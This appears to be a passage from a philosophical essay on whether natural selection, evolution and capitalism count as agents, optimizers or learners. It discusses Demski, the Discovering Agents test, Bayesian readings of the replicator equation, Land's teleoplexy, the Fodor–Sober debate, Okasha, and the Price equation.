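Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but he has trouble fitting it into his distinction between selection and control. His most promising criterion is that only the end result counts in selection, whereas in control every step counts and conditions may change along the way. Evolution looks more like control by that criterion, because every generation has to live in the world as it is and extinction is irreversible. Demski takes this as a sign that the criterion is incomplete, rather than as evidence that evolution is a control process.

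He also considers whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. A chess program searches through many possible moves but has to play one actual game, so both descriptions fit. With evolution, it often helps to apply the two terms to different things. Selection among birds produced the broken-wing display, while a bird performing it is a controller that uses its senses and muscles to lead a predator away. It would be a mistake to attribute the bird's ability to steer to the selection process.

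### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

The last test is for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

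Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 for left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or made the ice so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times in four, left would be the better choice. A mouse that had learned about the change would switch. The test includes a further check. If nothing the mouse did could affect whether it got the cheese, its choice should no longer depend on where the cheese was.

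A thermostat is a harder case. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. Designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that it forms one together with the process that created it. Similarly, they say that most AI systems trained by reward and punishment generally aren't agents once their policy stops changing, but that the larger system that includes the training is an agent.

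The same reasoning applies to the bird that feigns a broken wing. If predators began to ignore injured birds and chase healthy ones, each bird would keep fluttering by instinct, but the display would probably become rarer over many generations. So for this behaviour, the population together with selection may pass the test even though the individual bird fails it.

Whether selection looks like an agent also depends on how long it is observed. The chemist's plan to poison the resistant mutant at noon makes no difference that morning. But suppose she uses the poison every day and starts each tube with survivors from the previous one. From the second day, the tubes start with few or no resistant mutants. Kenton and colleagues let a system learn of a change through repeated trials and measure its policy once the learning has settled. An observer who watches for one morning would therefore find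 no agent, but one who watches for a month would find something that adapts to the poison.

This is the most serious challenge to the view that selection is not an agent, but it has limits. The proof that the method identifies agents without false positives assumes that agents choose the best policy after every change, and populations often don't, as the human retina shows. The test also treats learning from a warning the same as learning from losses. The rabbit breeder can act on a warning, but the RNA adapts to the poison only after it has destroyed the mutants. If an agent is something that chooses actions for their expected effects, selection isn't one on either time scale.

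### How much depends on the observer

| Definition or test | What it requires | Verdict for evolution | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A high-ranking outcome that chance would rarely produce | Optimizes, if the ranking is by copies left | The ranking and what counts as chance |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search for a represented objective | Not an optimizer | Almost nothing |
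| Flint | Convergence on a small target set despite disturbances | Yes for the RNA tube, unclear for life as a whole | The target, the system's boundary, the disturbances and the time allowed |
| Demski | Trying many candidates (selection) or steering one course (control) | Selection, with some features of control | Which kind of analysis to use |
| Kenton and colleagues | A policy that would adapt if its effects changed | Arguably an agent over many generations, but not in the short run | Whether to include the process that creates the behaviour, and the time scale |

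Only Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives an answer that is nearly independent of the observer, because that answer depends on what is inside the process. Under the other definitions, an observer must first choose a ranking or specify a population and a time span, but after that the answer depends on evidence. Two biologists who disagree about whether evolution is an agent may be discussing different systems, such as a single bird and a thousand generations of birds.

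The verdicts also support different predictions. A large number of bits describes what selection has already achieved. Convergence in Flint's sense is a reason to expect a population to recover from a disturbance, but only if enough of the right variants remain. Adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense is a reason to expect a behaviour to change after its consequences change. None of the three verdicts is a reason to expect selection to prepare for a danger that has not yet affected which animals survive and breed.

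## The view that evolution learns and capital thinks

Kenton and colleagues allowed that a population might pass a test for agency if someone watched it over many generations. Other writers make stronger claims. Some mathematicians and biologists hold that evolution learns in much the same sense as a statistician or an AI system does. The British philosopher Nick Land holds that capitalism is itself an intelligence.

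### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs given evidence. Suppose a woman knows she has one of three urns. In urn A 20 percent of the balls are red, in urn B 40 percent, and in urn C 80 percent. She starts with a probability of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and draws a red ball. To apply the rule, she multiplies each probability by the chance of drawing red from that urn (the *likelihood*) and divides each product by the sum of all three.

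The same arithmetic describes selection in a population of three types that always produce offspring like themselves. According to what biologists call the *replicator equation*,

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

| | Beliefs about urns A, B and C | Shares of three types |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Multiply by | Chance of red: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | Fitness: 1, 2, 4 |
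| Products | 0.10, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Divide by the total | 0.38, the overall chance of red | 1.9, the mean fitness |
| After | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |

The results agree because only the ratio 1:2:4 matters. Harper (2009) and Shalizi (2009) noticed this independently, Harper in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* and Shalizi in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*.

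Harper describes the population as gaining information about its environment. He measures its distance from a stable mix of types by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. He proves that selection reduces this distance in every generation once the population is near such a mix. In the example above, the third type eventually takes over, so the distance is log₂(1/share of the third type). It falls from 2.3 bits to 1.2 after one generation and 0.6 after two.

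Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to selection in a fluctuating environment. A few unusually dry years can make drought-resistant plants common in a wet region, much as a run of unlikely draws can mislead the woman about which urn she has. If the fluctuations average out, selection eventually favours the types with the highest long-run fitness, although the population loses diversity on the way.

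Supporters of the comparison also point out its limits. Harper notes that a type's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, whereas the chance of drawing red from urn C doesn't depend on what anyone believes about urn A. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case of the replicator equation. Shalizi wrote that Bayesian updating "also follows the replicator equation", but this doesn't imply that everything following the equation is inference. Three bank accounts holding £50, £30 and £20 would follow it if their balances grew by factors of 1, 2 and 4, and the wealth of competing traders follows it in some models.

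Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that selection matches Bayes' rule only in an infinitely large population without mutation. Mutation is a problem because the rule moves probability between hypotheses according to the evidence but never turns one hypothesis into another. A more elaborate form of inference matches evolution more closely. If someone might swap the urns between draws, the woman should shift a little probability from each urn to the others before looking at the next ball. Akyıldız, in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), showed that mutation followed by selection has the form of this procedure. But the woman would set the size of the shift by how often swaps happen, while a population's mutation rate need not match how fast its surroundings change.

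Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. A mutant and its parent share nearly all their genes and live in the same environment, so they are like a treated patient and an untreated one. Selection then keeps the mutations that do no harm. This comparison includes mutation, but it exaggerates what a population retains. An experimenter can record that a drug is harmful and stop using it, but a population that loses a harmful mutant has no such record, and the same mutation can occur again in the next generation.

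### Genes as learners

Another comparison is with an algorithm called *multiplicative weights*, which helps someone choose repeatedly between options without knowing which is best. She gives each option a weight, and after every round she multiplies that weight by a larger factor the better the option did. Over time she relies more on the options that have worked.

In 2014, Chastain and colleagues argued that sexual reproduction makes genes behave as if they were using this algorithm. In their model, each gene is a player in a game, and its versions are its options. All the players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism they produce together. A version's frequency in the population serves as its weight. If two versions are equally common and one gives its carriers 1 percent higher fitness on average, its share rises from 50 to about 50.25 percent in a generation. The proof assumes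 that selection is weak and that the versions of different genes stay statistically independent.

Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, confirmed the match and extended it to more general conditions. But they rejected a conclusion that Chastain and colleagues had drawn from it, arguing that the sexual dynamics imply nothing about the resulting population beyond what follows from the fact that it converges.

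The two comparisons also differ in what they treat as the learner. Harper treats the whole population as one learner, while Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a separate learner. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) also mentions models in which individual players use Bayes' rule to work out their opponents' strategies while selection acts on the players in the usual way. All three can describe the same births and deaths, so a match with a learning rule doesn't show where a mind would be, if there were one.

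### Learning from past environments

Bayes' rule can only be used to choose among the hypotheses someone has listed. Shalizi studied what happens when all of them are wrong, and found conditions under which updating settles on those closest to the truth. Selection is likewise limited to the variants that exist. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) go further in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, arguing that evolution can use past experience in something like the way a learning system does, partly because selection can change which variants arise.

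An imaginary population of lizards shows how this could work. The climate keeps changing, favouring longer legs for a while and then shorter ones, but a lizard always runs best if its four legs match. In some lizards, a separate gene controls each leg, so most mutations leave the animal lame. In others, one gene affects all four legs, so a single mutation can produce a long-legged lizard that runs well. Whenever the climate changes, lizards with the shared gene are more likely to have offspring that suit it, so this way of developing spreads too. If a later climate favours longer legs than any ancestor had, the population will produce them quickly, generalizing from earlier cases to a new one.

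It can also generalize wrongly. If long hind legs and short front ones work better in the new climate, the shared gene will get in the way. The example also adds to Yudkowsky's point about the human eye, because whether one mutation can change two things at once depends on how an animal develops, which is itself a product of evolution. But selection would have favored a developmental link between the eye's nerves and its light-sensitive cells only if moving them together had helped earlier animals.

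Mutation in these lizards is still blind by the formal test that Kronfeldner adopted from Sober. Matching legs arise together because they helped earlier lizards, and they would arise just as often if they were about to become useless. Yet the variants can fit new conditions much more often than they would by chance, if those conditions resemble the old ones. Human learning depends on a similar condition. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past performance were no guide to the future.

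In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016), an essay for The Conversation, Watson concludes that when the eye turns out to be easy to evolve, people might call evolution "very smart" for having found the right building blocks. He notes that Wallace, late in life, used the phrase "intelligent evolution" to argue for divine intervention, and suggests that it could come to mean the opposite. Yudkowsky called evolution stupid because of the time and material it uses. That is a different standard, so both could be right. But physics or luck can also make a problem easy, so "smart" seems fair only where earlier selection made the useful variants common.

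### From learning to wanting

Even if evolution learns, it may not want anything. Bayes' rule is about beliefs, not desires. The woman with the urn should arrive at 0.42 whether she hopes for C because someone has promised her a prize for it or dreads C because she has bet against it.

The mathematics doesn't determine which quantity would count as evolution's desire. Fitness corresponds to the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which makes it evidence, but to the payoff in multiplicative weights, which makes it a reward. Both descriptions fit the same births and deaths. Someone who says that evolution wants fitness has chosen the second description, a choice the equation doesn't justify.

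The identity also does not mean that a population can plan. The woman can use her probabilities to decide whether to accept a bet on the next ball. A share of 0.42 in a population is only the proportion of organisms of a certain type. It affects the next generation because those organisms breed, but nothing uses it to choose between actions.

A supporter of evolutionary learning can reply that this asks too much. A child can learn to ride a bicycle without being able to say what she has learned, and many trained AI systems contain no list of the rules they follow. If learning means getting better at new tasks because of experience with earlier ones, a learner doesn't need an inner model that anyone could identify. This seems right, and it makes whether evolution learns an empirical question. Biologists could compare populations whose ancestors lived through many related environments with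 populations whose ancestors did not, and see which adapt faster to a new environment of the same kind.

But the reply supports only the claim that evolution learns. The imaginary lizards would adapt quickly to a fifth climate if it resembled the first four, but nothing the account describes would lead them, or the population, to seek it out.

### Land's claim that capital is an intelligence

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues from feedback rather than learning theory. He contrasts the thermostat, which corrects any departure from a set temperature, with processes whose output adds to its own cause. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound builds to a howl. He thinks modern capitalism works this way, because commerce and industry keep stimulating each other.

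Land describes the mechanism in *Teleoplexy*, a set of numbered notes that Urbanomic published in 2014. People divert resources from immediate consumption into better means of production. A fisherman who gives up a day's catch to weave a net will catch more fish afterwards, and he can sell some to buy a boat. Across an economy, profit pays for technology, which brings in more profit for owners to reinvest. Markets select in the same direction, since capital flows to whatever is more productive and competitive. Land therefore meets the social theorist Jon Elster's demand that anyone who explains a practice by its benefits describe a process that could sustain it.

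Land says of this circuit that "It grows in order to grow", and he calls mankind its temporary host. He means that people built machines to meet their needs, but as the circuit tightens, meeting those needs becomes a way of producing more machines. He calls this twisted kind of purpose "teleoplexy" and says that it is "indistinguishable from intelligence". He also says that it can't be told apart from *teleonomy*, the biologists' term for the apparent purposefulness of living things, and calls it a simulation of purpose. Here he is closer to Dennett than his reputation suggests.

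Elsewhere Land is more literal. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes a 1993 essay in which Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". D'Ancona takes this to mean that the future acts on the past. Land also rejects the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. In a post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land argues that some values are inherent in advanced intelligence, mainly the "basic AI drives" described by the researcher Steve Omohundro, such as acquiring resources. So he sees nothing odd in an intelligence whose only aim is to become more capable.

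Land names Karl Marx among those who saw part of this, and quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten revolution. A passage in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) is closer to Land's view. Marx contrasts a weaver who sells linen to buy a Bible, and is then finished, with a merchant who spends £100 on cotton in order to sell it for £110. The merchant can start again with the £110 and has no natural stopping point. Marx wrote that value becomes an "automatic subject" as it passes from money to goods and back while growing, and he described the capitalist as capital personified. But he explained the growth by what people do, arguing that workers produce more value than they receive in wages. Land keeps the idea of a subject that grows by itself but leaves out this explanation.

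### Growth without a target

Feedback of this kind can give a process a direction without giving it a goal. Suppose a firm has £100 of capital, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests everything. After ten years it has about £259. If a fire destroys half of its capital in the fifth year, it will have about £130 instead, and as long as the rate of return stays the same, its capital will remain half of what it would have been without the fire. A thermostat, by contrast, brings the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window. By Flint's definition of an optimizing system, then, it makes more sense to say that the thermostat has a target than that runaway growth does.

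Land expects growth to speed up, because technology raises the rate of return. He gives no equation, but a simple one would make the rate proportional to the capital. Starting from £100 and 10 percent, capital after *t* years would be

£100 / (1 − 0.1t),

or £200 after five years, £1,000 after nine, and infinite after ten. Some limit must interrupt the process before then. Land accepts that explosions can rarely be sustained. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on his idea of capital, sets the threat of climate change against his vision of the future and doubts that capital could break away from human beings as he imagines.

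His best evidence for something like a mind is asset prices. As *Teleoplexy* points out, the price of an asset today includes forecasts of what it will earn. An economy therefore contains representations of the future, which the RNA tube did not, and by the strict definition it isn't blind. This also makes the "invasion from the future" less mysterious, since investors can pay to build a technology because they expect it to be profitable. However, investors and their computers make the forecasts, and each forecast is about the return on a particular asset. If a government made it more profitable to hold land than to build factories, many investors would buy land, even if the economy then grew more slowly. An agent that wanted growth for its own sake would try to prevent this.

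Land could answer that such an economy would no longer be fully capitalist. He writes that anything able to feed acceleration consistently will be capital "by essence", and treats whatever slows it as an inhibition. But if capital is whatever accelerates, no observation could show that it fails to pursue acceleration. The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a related complaint in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he defends his polemical tone by arguing that politeness toward a position immune to reasons is a form of complicity. Land wrote in 2014 that accelerationism would eventually have to measure teleoplexy, and that turning prices into data for this purpose was extremely difficult. Without such a measure, the claim can't support the kind of bet Dennett would use to distinguish a real pattern from astrology.

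## The view that selection has no goals and should not be given any

Land describes capitalism as an intelligence with a single aim. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that no selection process has aims, and that scholars should stop attributing aims to selection, even for convenience. They differ in their reasons and in how much talk of goals they would give up.

### Arches and spandrels

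The most radical argument comes from *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. It relies on Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. Hearts that pump also thump, so the two traits must spread or disappear together. A breeder could still select for the pumping, because she can want one trait without caring about the other. Natural selection has no desires, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that it "cannot, as it were, tell the arches from the spandrels" (quoted in *What Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini got wrong*, 2011). Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches, and biologists use the word for by-products.

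Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits it favours.
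3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

It would follow that hearts were never selected for pumping rather than thumping. Biologists define an adaptation as a trait that spread because there was selection for it, so a theory of adaptation would also be impossible. Dennett's free-floating rationales would also fail, since "hearts exist because they pump" would be no truer than "hearts exist because they thump".

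Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits makes animals leave more offspring, but they deny that natural selection can respond to this fact. They also accept that scientists can tell causes from mere correlations. Someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice, for example, can find out which was responsible by trying the scotch alone and then iced water.

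### A toy that sorts by size

Sober thinks this concession defeats the argument. By his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask what mechanism connects a trait causing success with selection for that trait. Sober answers that no mechanism could connect them, because they are the same thing.

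He illustrates the definition with a child's toy that contains balls of three sizes and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. The large balls are red, the middling ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of small balls and of green balls, but selection for small ones only, because a small ball painted red would still fall through and a large ball painted green would stay at the top. The toy has no mind, and we can see why size matters without knowing any law about such toys.

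Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that the user decides whether staying up or falling through counts as success, but replies that the sieve sorts by size either way. In nature, he argues, nobody has to decide what counts as success, because selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) quotes at length from an earlier paper in which Fodor granted that a similar device sorts marbles by shape rather than colour because of how it works. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't settle what is selected for in the same way.

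Experiments can often show which of two traits that occur together was selected for. Fodor's 2007 test case, which Poole discusses in *Natural selection*, was whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two always go together on snow, but white bears on dark rock would be white without matching. If they hunted no better there than brown bears, the advantage on snow must have come from the match. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, and compare the results. The method fails only where no experiment could separate the traits. Nobody can change a ball's diameter without changing its circumference, so there may be no fact about which of these a toy that sorts balls is sorting by, but nothing in biology depends on whether there is one.

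In a 2010 conversation with Sober, Fodor said that the book's main thesis was instead that there can be no *theory* of selection for. Being large helps some animals and being small helps others. He compared fitness to wealth, which people acquire by inheritance, cunning, luck or highway robbery, so there can be no general theory of getting rich. Sober replied that an effect can depend on many circumstances and still obey laws. For example, the pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the position of every other body.

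Sober's example of a law is based on R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, which mate at random and produce 100 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the average male has 1.25 offspring and the average female has 5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who has a daughter instead of a son can expect four times as many grandchildren from her. There will therefore be selection for producing daughters in *any* population of this kind. Sober admits that this model has little in common with a model of altruism, for example. A theory of selection is a collection of such models, together with rules for what happens to a trait once there is selection for it. This is less unified than Fodor wanted, but it is enough to support claims about what would have happened, and the second step of the argument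 requires only that.

### Darwinian paranoia

Godfrey-Smith criticized Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book in "It Got Eaten", published in the *London Review of Books*. He has his own objection to goal language, which is that it misleads the people who use it. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he calls it a trap to describe evolution as a contest between entities with agendas. He allows that such descriptions can help, but says they are hard to give up because they engage the habits of mind that people use on one another. He borrows Richard Francis's term *Darwinian paranoia* for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". A biologist who has explained a trait by a hidden agenda may replace it with another agenda, but she will be reluctant to settle for a list of causes.

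Dennett called the label a brilliant piece of propaganda. He had expected the book to include a "parade of Bad Examples", biologists whom this way of thinking had led into fruitless research, but he found none. The complaint was fair, and Veit tries to answer it in *Agential thinking* (2021).

Veit's evidence includes a 1944 psychology experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a large square. Viewers readily attributed intentions to the shapes. The experiment is a reason not to trust a story about goals merely because it comes easily, but it doesn't show that such stories have harmed biology.

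Veit's example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which normally floats freely in broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds their daughter cells together, and they form a mat across the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that get the oxygen without making glue. Biologists call these mutants "cheats", and they multiply until the mat falls apart. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also be the mat's means of reproduction, since they can leave it and survive its collapse. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014, starting with 140 beakers. Groups whose life cycle included cheats reached higher group fitness than groups from which the experimenters removed them. Veit finds the hypothesis almost obvious in hindsight and thinks the word "cheat" made it hard to see.

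His other case is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that responds to starvation by gathering into a structure in which only some cells survive, as spores. One laboratory strain could produce spores only by joining cells of another strain. That strain first ruined the cooperation it depended on, then mutated into a type that did very well by itself. The biologist Corina Tarnita proposes replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers", so that nobody assumes in advance which is good for the group.

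These examples are weaker than Veit needs. The trouble seems to come more from the moral overtones of "cheat" than from the idea of an agent, and Rainey and Kerr reached their hypothesis while using the word, even in their title. Veit also hasn't compared biologists who talk this way with biologists who don't, and he says himself that such language doesn't entirely prevent new hypotheses and sometimes produces them.

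Godfrey-Smith discusses a better example, which Dennett passed over. Under Lewontin's conditions, offspring need only resemble their parents, so a population can evolve even if nothing in it is ever copied exactly. Describing evolution as the pursuit of goals can obscure this. An agent with a long-term goal has to last long enough to achieve it, at least in the form of copies. Anyone who describes evolution this way will therefore look for something that lasts, and will probably settle on genes, as Richard Dawkins did in *The Selfish Gene*. They may then wrongly conclude that evolution requires long-lasting copies. In this case the mistake does come from thinking about agents, and a neutral vocabulary would have avoided it.

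Dennett defends the intentional stance by saying that it is meant as a tool, not a plain description. Andy Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, adds that the tool is justified because treating organisms as strategists has helped biologists understand things that would otherwise have stayed mysterious. Okasha replies that a habit can be widespread without being useful, especially if it is as hard to break as Godfrey-Smith says. Both points could be true, since the stance might help biologists understand a salmon but mislead them about a gene.

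### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two types of agential thinking. *Type 1* treats something that selection has produced, usually an organism, as an agent with goals. *Type 2* treats selection itself as the agent, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chose a design.

Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified. A cactus has no beliefs, but a biologist can think of its spines as a strategy against grazing animals and be right about why cacti have them. Some organisms also pursue goals in a more ordinary sense. Salmon travel thousands of kilometres back to the stream where they hatched. Okasha told Carroll in *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution* that a biologist seeing this for the first time would naturally ask what the salmon were trying to achieve. But he considers it illegitimate to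 suppose that selection has "an eye on the future".

Veit, in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), agrees that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, because it has often led people to see selection as having a direction and to expect ever fitter and eventually perfect organisms. Hannah Rubin has defended type 2 thinking, and Dennett would say that "Mother Nature chose hearts for pumping" marks the difference between selection for and selection of. Sober's definition also marks this difference, but it uses the word "causes" and doesn't suggest a plan.

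Type 1 thinking also requires what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. If they evolved for conflicting reasons, nobody can say what the organism as a whole is trying to do.

Some flowering plants fail this condition because of genes in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. Suppose an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100 through its pollen, and a mitochondrial mutation stops a plant from making pollen but lets it use the saved resources to produce 120 seeds.

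| | Ordinary plant | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds produced | 100 | 120 |
| Seeds fathered through pollen | 100 | 0 |
| Offspring that inherit its mitochondria | 100 | 120 |
| Average copies passed on of a gene in the cell nucleus | 100 | 60 |

The last row assumes that a nuclear gene has an even chance of reaching each offspring. The mutation spreads because the plant's mitochondria reach 20 percent more offspring, although its nuclear genes reach 40 percent fewer. Male sterility makes no sense as a goal of the plant, but Okasha says biologists can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes. The sterility genes in Lewontin's mice are similar. Groups also often fail the condition because their members have their own interests, so Okasha would treat only very tightly integrated groups as agents.

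In a review that shares the book's title, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson doubts that the unity condition can settle what counts as an agent. Almost every organism contains some genetic conflict, so if unity had to be complete, there would be no biological agents. Humans are hardly unified either, yet people describe them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, a determined biologist could say that the plant tolerates its sterility. Wilson also discusses fire ants whose workers behead queens that carry a different combination of versions of the gene *Gp-9*. One can say that the gene is eliminating a rival, or simply that the workers attack queens that smell wrong.

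Wilson is right that Okasha gives no measure of how much conflict is too much. But describing a plant as "tolerating" sterility does little to predict what will happen next. The table implies that a nuclear gene that restored pollen could spread, because it would recover the lost offspring. A biologist finds this out by asking which genes gain. Even a loose version of the condition counts against treating selection itself as an agent, since selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping them.

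### "It benefits capital"

Social scientists also explain practices by their benefits, usually without natural selection to support the explanation. In a 1982 article on Marxism and game theory, Elster argued that such a *functional explanation* requires a practice to benefit some group in a way that the people who follow it don't intend and whose source the group doesn't recognize. The benefit must also help to maintain the practice through a feedback loop that passes through the group. Elster complained that social scientists tended to demonstrate the benefit but assume the loop. Natural selection provides such a loop in biology, but he saw no equally general mechanism in society.

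One of his examples was a passage in the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx observes that the rule of capital grows stronger when able people without money can get credit and become capitalists. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why banks lend to them. A bank lends to an able borrower because it expects to be repaid with interest, and it would do so whether or not the loan strengthened capital as a whole. The benefit to capital could be like the thump of the heart, a real effect that played no part in sustaining its cause.

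The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended Marx's theory of history, replied that people can have good grounds for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to think that animals had certain organs because those organs were useful, though they could not explain how. Similarly, a historian might find that a kind of institution appears wherever it would benefit the ruling class, and seldom anywhere else.

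Cohen is right that evidence of a connection can come before an account of how it works. But his historian still has the problem of the green balls, because lending to poor but able people may strengthen capital in the same places where it is profitable for banks. To separate the two, she would need cases where such loans were profitable but did not strengthen capital in general, or strengthened it without being profitable. She could also look for a loop that works on whole societies, as Friedrich Hayek did when he argued that groups with better rules displace others, but she would then need evidence of that displacement.

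In 1996, Philip Pettit proposed that a benefit can explain something even where no selection has occurred. Suppose the lawyers in a town all have lunch at the same club. They go out of habit, and they happen to meet most of their clients there. No lawyer has ever stopped going and lost business, so meeting clients explains neither how the custom began nor why anyone goes today. But if some lawyers did stop, they would lose clients and probably come back, so the benefit explains why the custom is *resilient*. Pettit called this "virtual selection", since the selection would happen only if it were needed.

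This rescues many functional explanations but makes them more modest. It also shows what is wrong with "it benefits capital" as an explanation of the banks' behavior. If the banks stopped lending to able borrowers, their own lost profits would bring them back, just as lost clients would bring back the lawyers. Harm to capital as a whole would not have this effect unless someone noticed it and acted.

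### What selection explains without an agent

Godfrey-Smith, Okasha and Elster all accept that natural selection explains traits. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's position is less clear. Fodor wrote in 2008 that the theory of natural selection can't explain how traits are distributed in populations, and according to Prospect's *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, their book implies that selection explains no trait at all. But they accept that natural historians can describe, case by case, the chain of causes by which a trait became universal. If Sober's definition of "selection for" is right, a chain in which pumping blood helped animals reproduce is selection for pumping blood.

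According to *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), even Sober argued that selection can't explain why any individual organism has the traits it does. It can explain why a population consists of white bears, but not why a particular bear is white rather than brown.

Lewontin, reviewing the book in the New York Review of Books, noted that a minority of evolutionary biologists only want to show that an inherited difference brings an advantage and don't care why. They could use "selection of" alone. He also suggested, in a line that HuffPost quotes, that biologists might stop saying "natural selection" and speak of "differential rates of survival and reproduction". Darwin would have lost a convenient subject for his verbs, but little else would be lost. "Animals with hearts left more offspring because their hearts pumped blood" still distinguishes the pumping from the thumping, without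 implying that anyone chose anything.

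## Whether selection pushes toward any fixed target

A process could push steadily in one direction without choosing anything, as gravity does. For natural selection, the usual candidate for that direction is greater fitness. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a split among biologists over whether selection maximizes fitness. Ecologists often start from the premise that it does, and some of their textbooks list this as an assumption. Most population geneticists, who study mathematically how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify the premise. Birch thinks both sides should be uneasy, since geneticists who reject the premise still have to explain why so many organisms are so well adapted.

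### The Price equation

The dispute is easiest to follow from George Price's early-1970s formula for how the average of any trait changes in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it for ordinary organisms before modelling AI systems that design their successors.

Suppose that type *i* makes up a share xᵢ of a population, has fitness wᵢ and has the value zᵢ of some trait, such as height. A bar marks an average, so w̄ is the mean fitness. The derivation takes three steps:

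1. Selection changes each type's share from xᵢ to xᵢwᵢ/w̄, as in the replicator equation.
2. Offspring may differ from their parents. If the offspring of type *i* differ by Δzᵢ on average, the new average of the trait is the sum of (xᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) over all types.
3. Subtracting the old average, which is the sum of xᵢzᵢ, gives the change:

Δz̄ = Σ xᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ.

The first sum is a covariance. It is positive if types with more of the trait leave more offspring than average, and negative if they leave fewer. The second sum is the average difference between offspring and parents, with each parent counted once for every offspring. Biologists usually write the result as

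Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where E is an average over the parents.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. The mean fitness is 2 and the covariance is 5, so selection adds 2.5 cm to the average height of 15 cm. But if the offspring of the tall plants reach only 18 cm, the second term subtracts 1.5 cm, and the new average is 16 cm.

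The equation applies to any trait, not just height. It would hold just as well for the number of leaves, or for numbers someone assigned to the plants at random. It therefore describes what selection does to a trait without specifying a target for selection.

### Fisher's theorem

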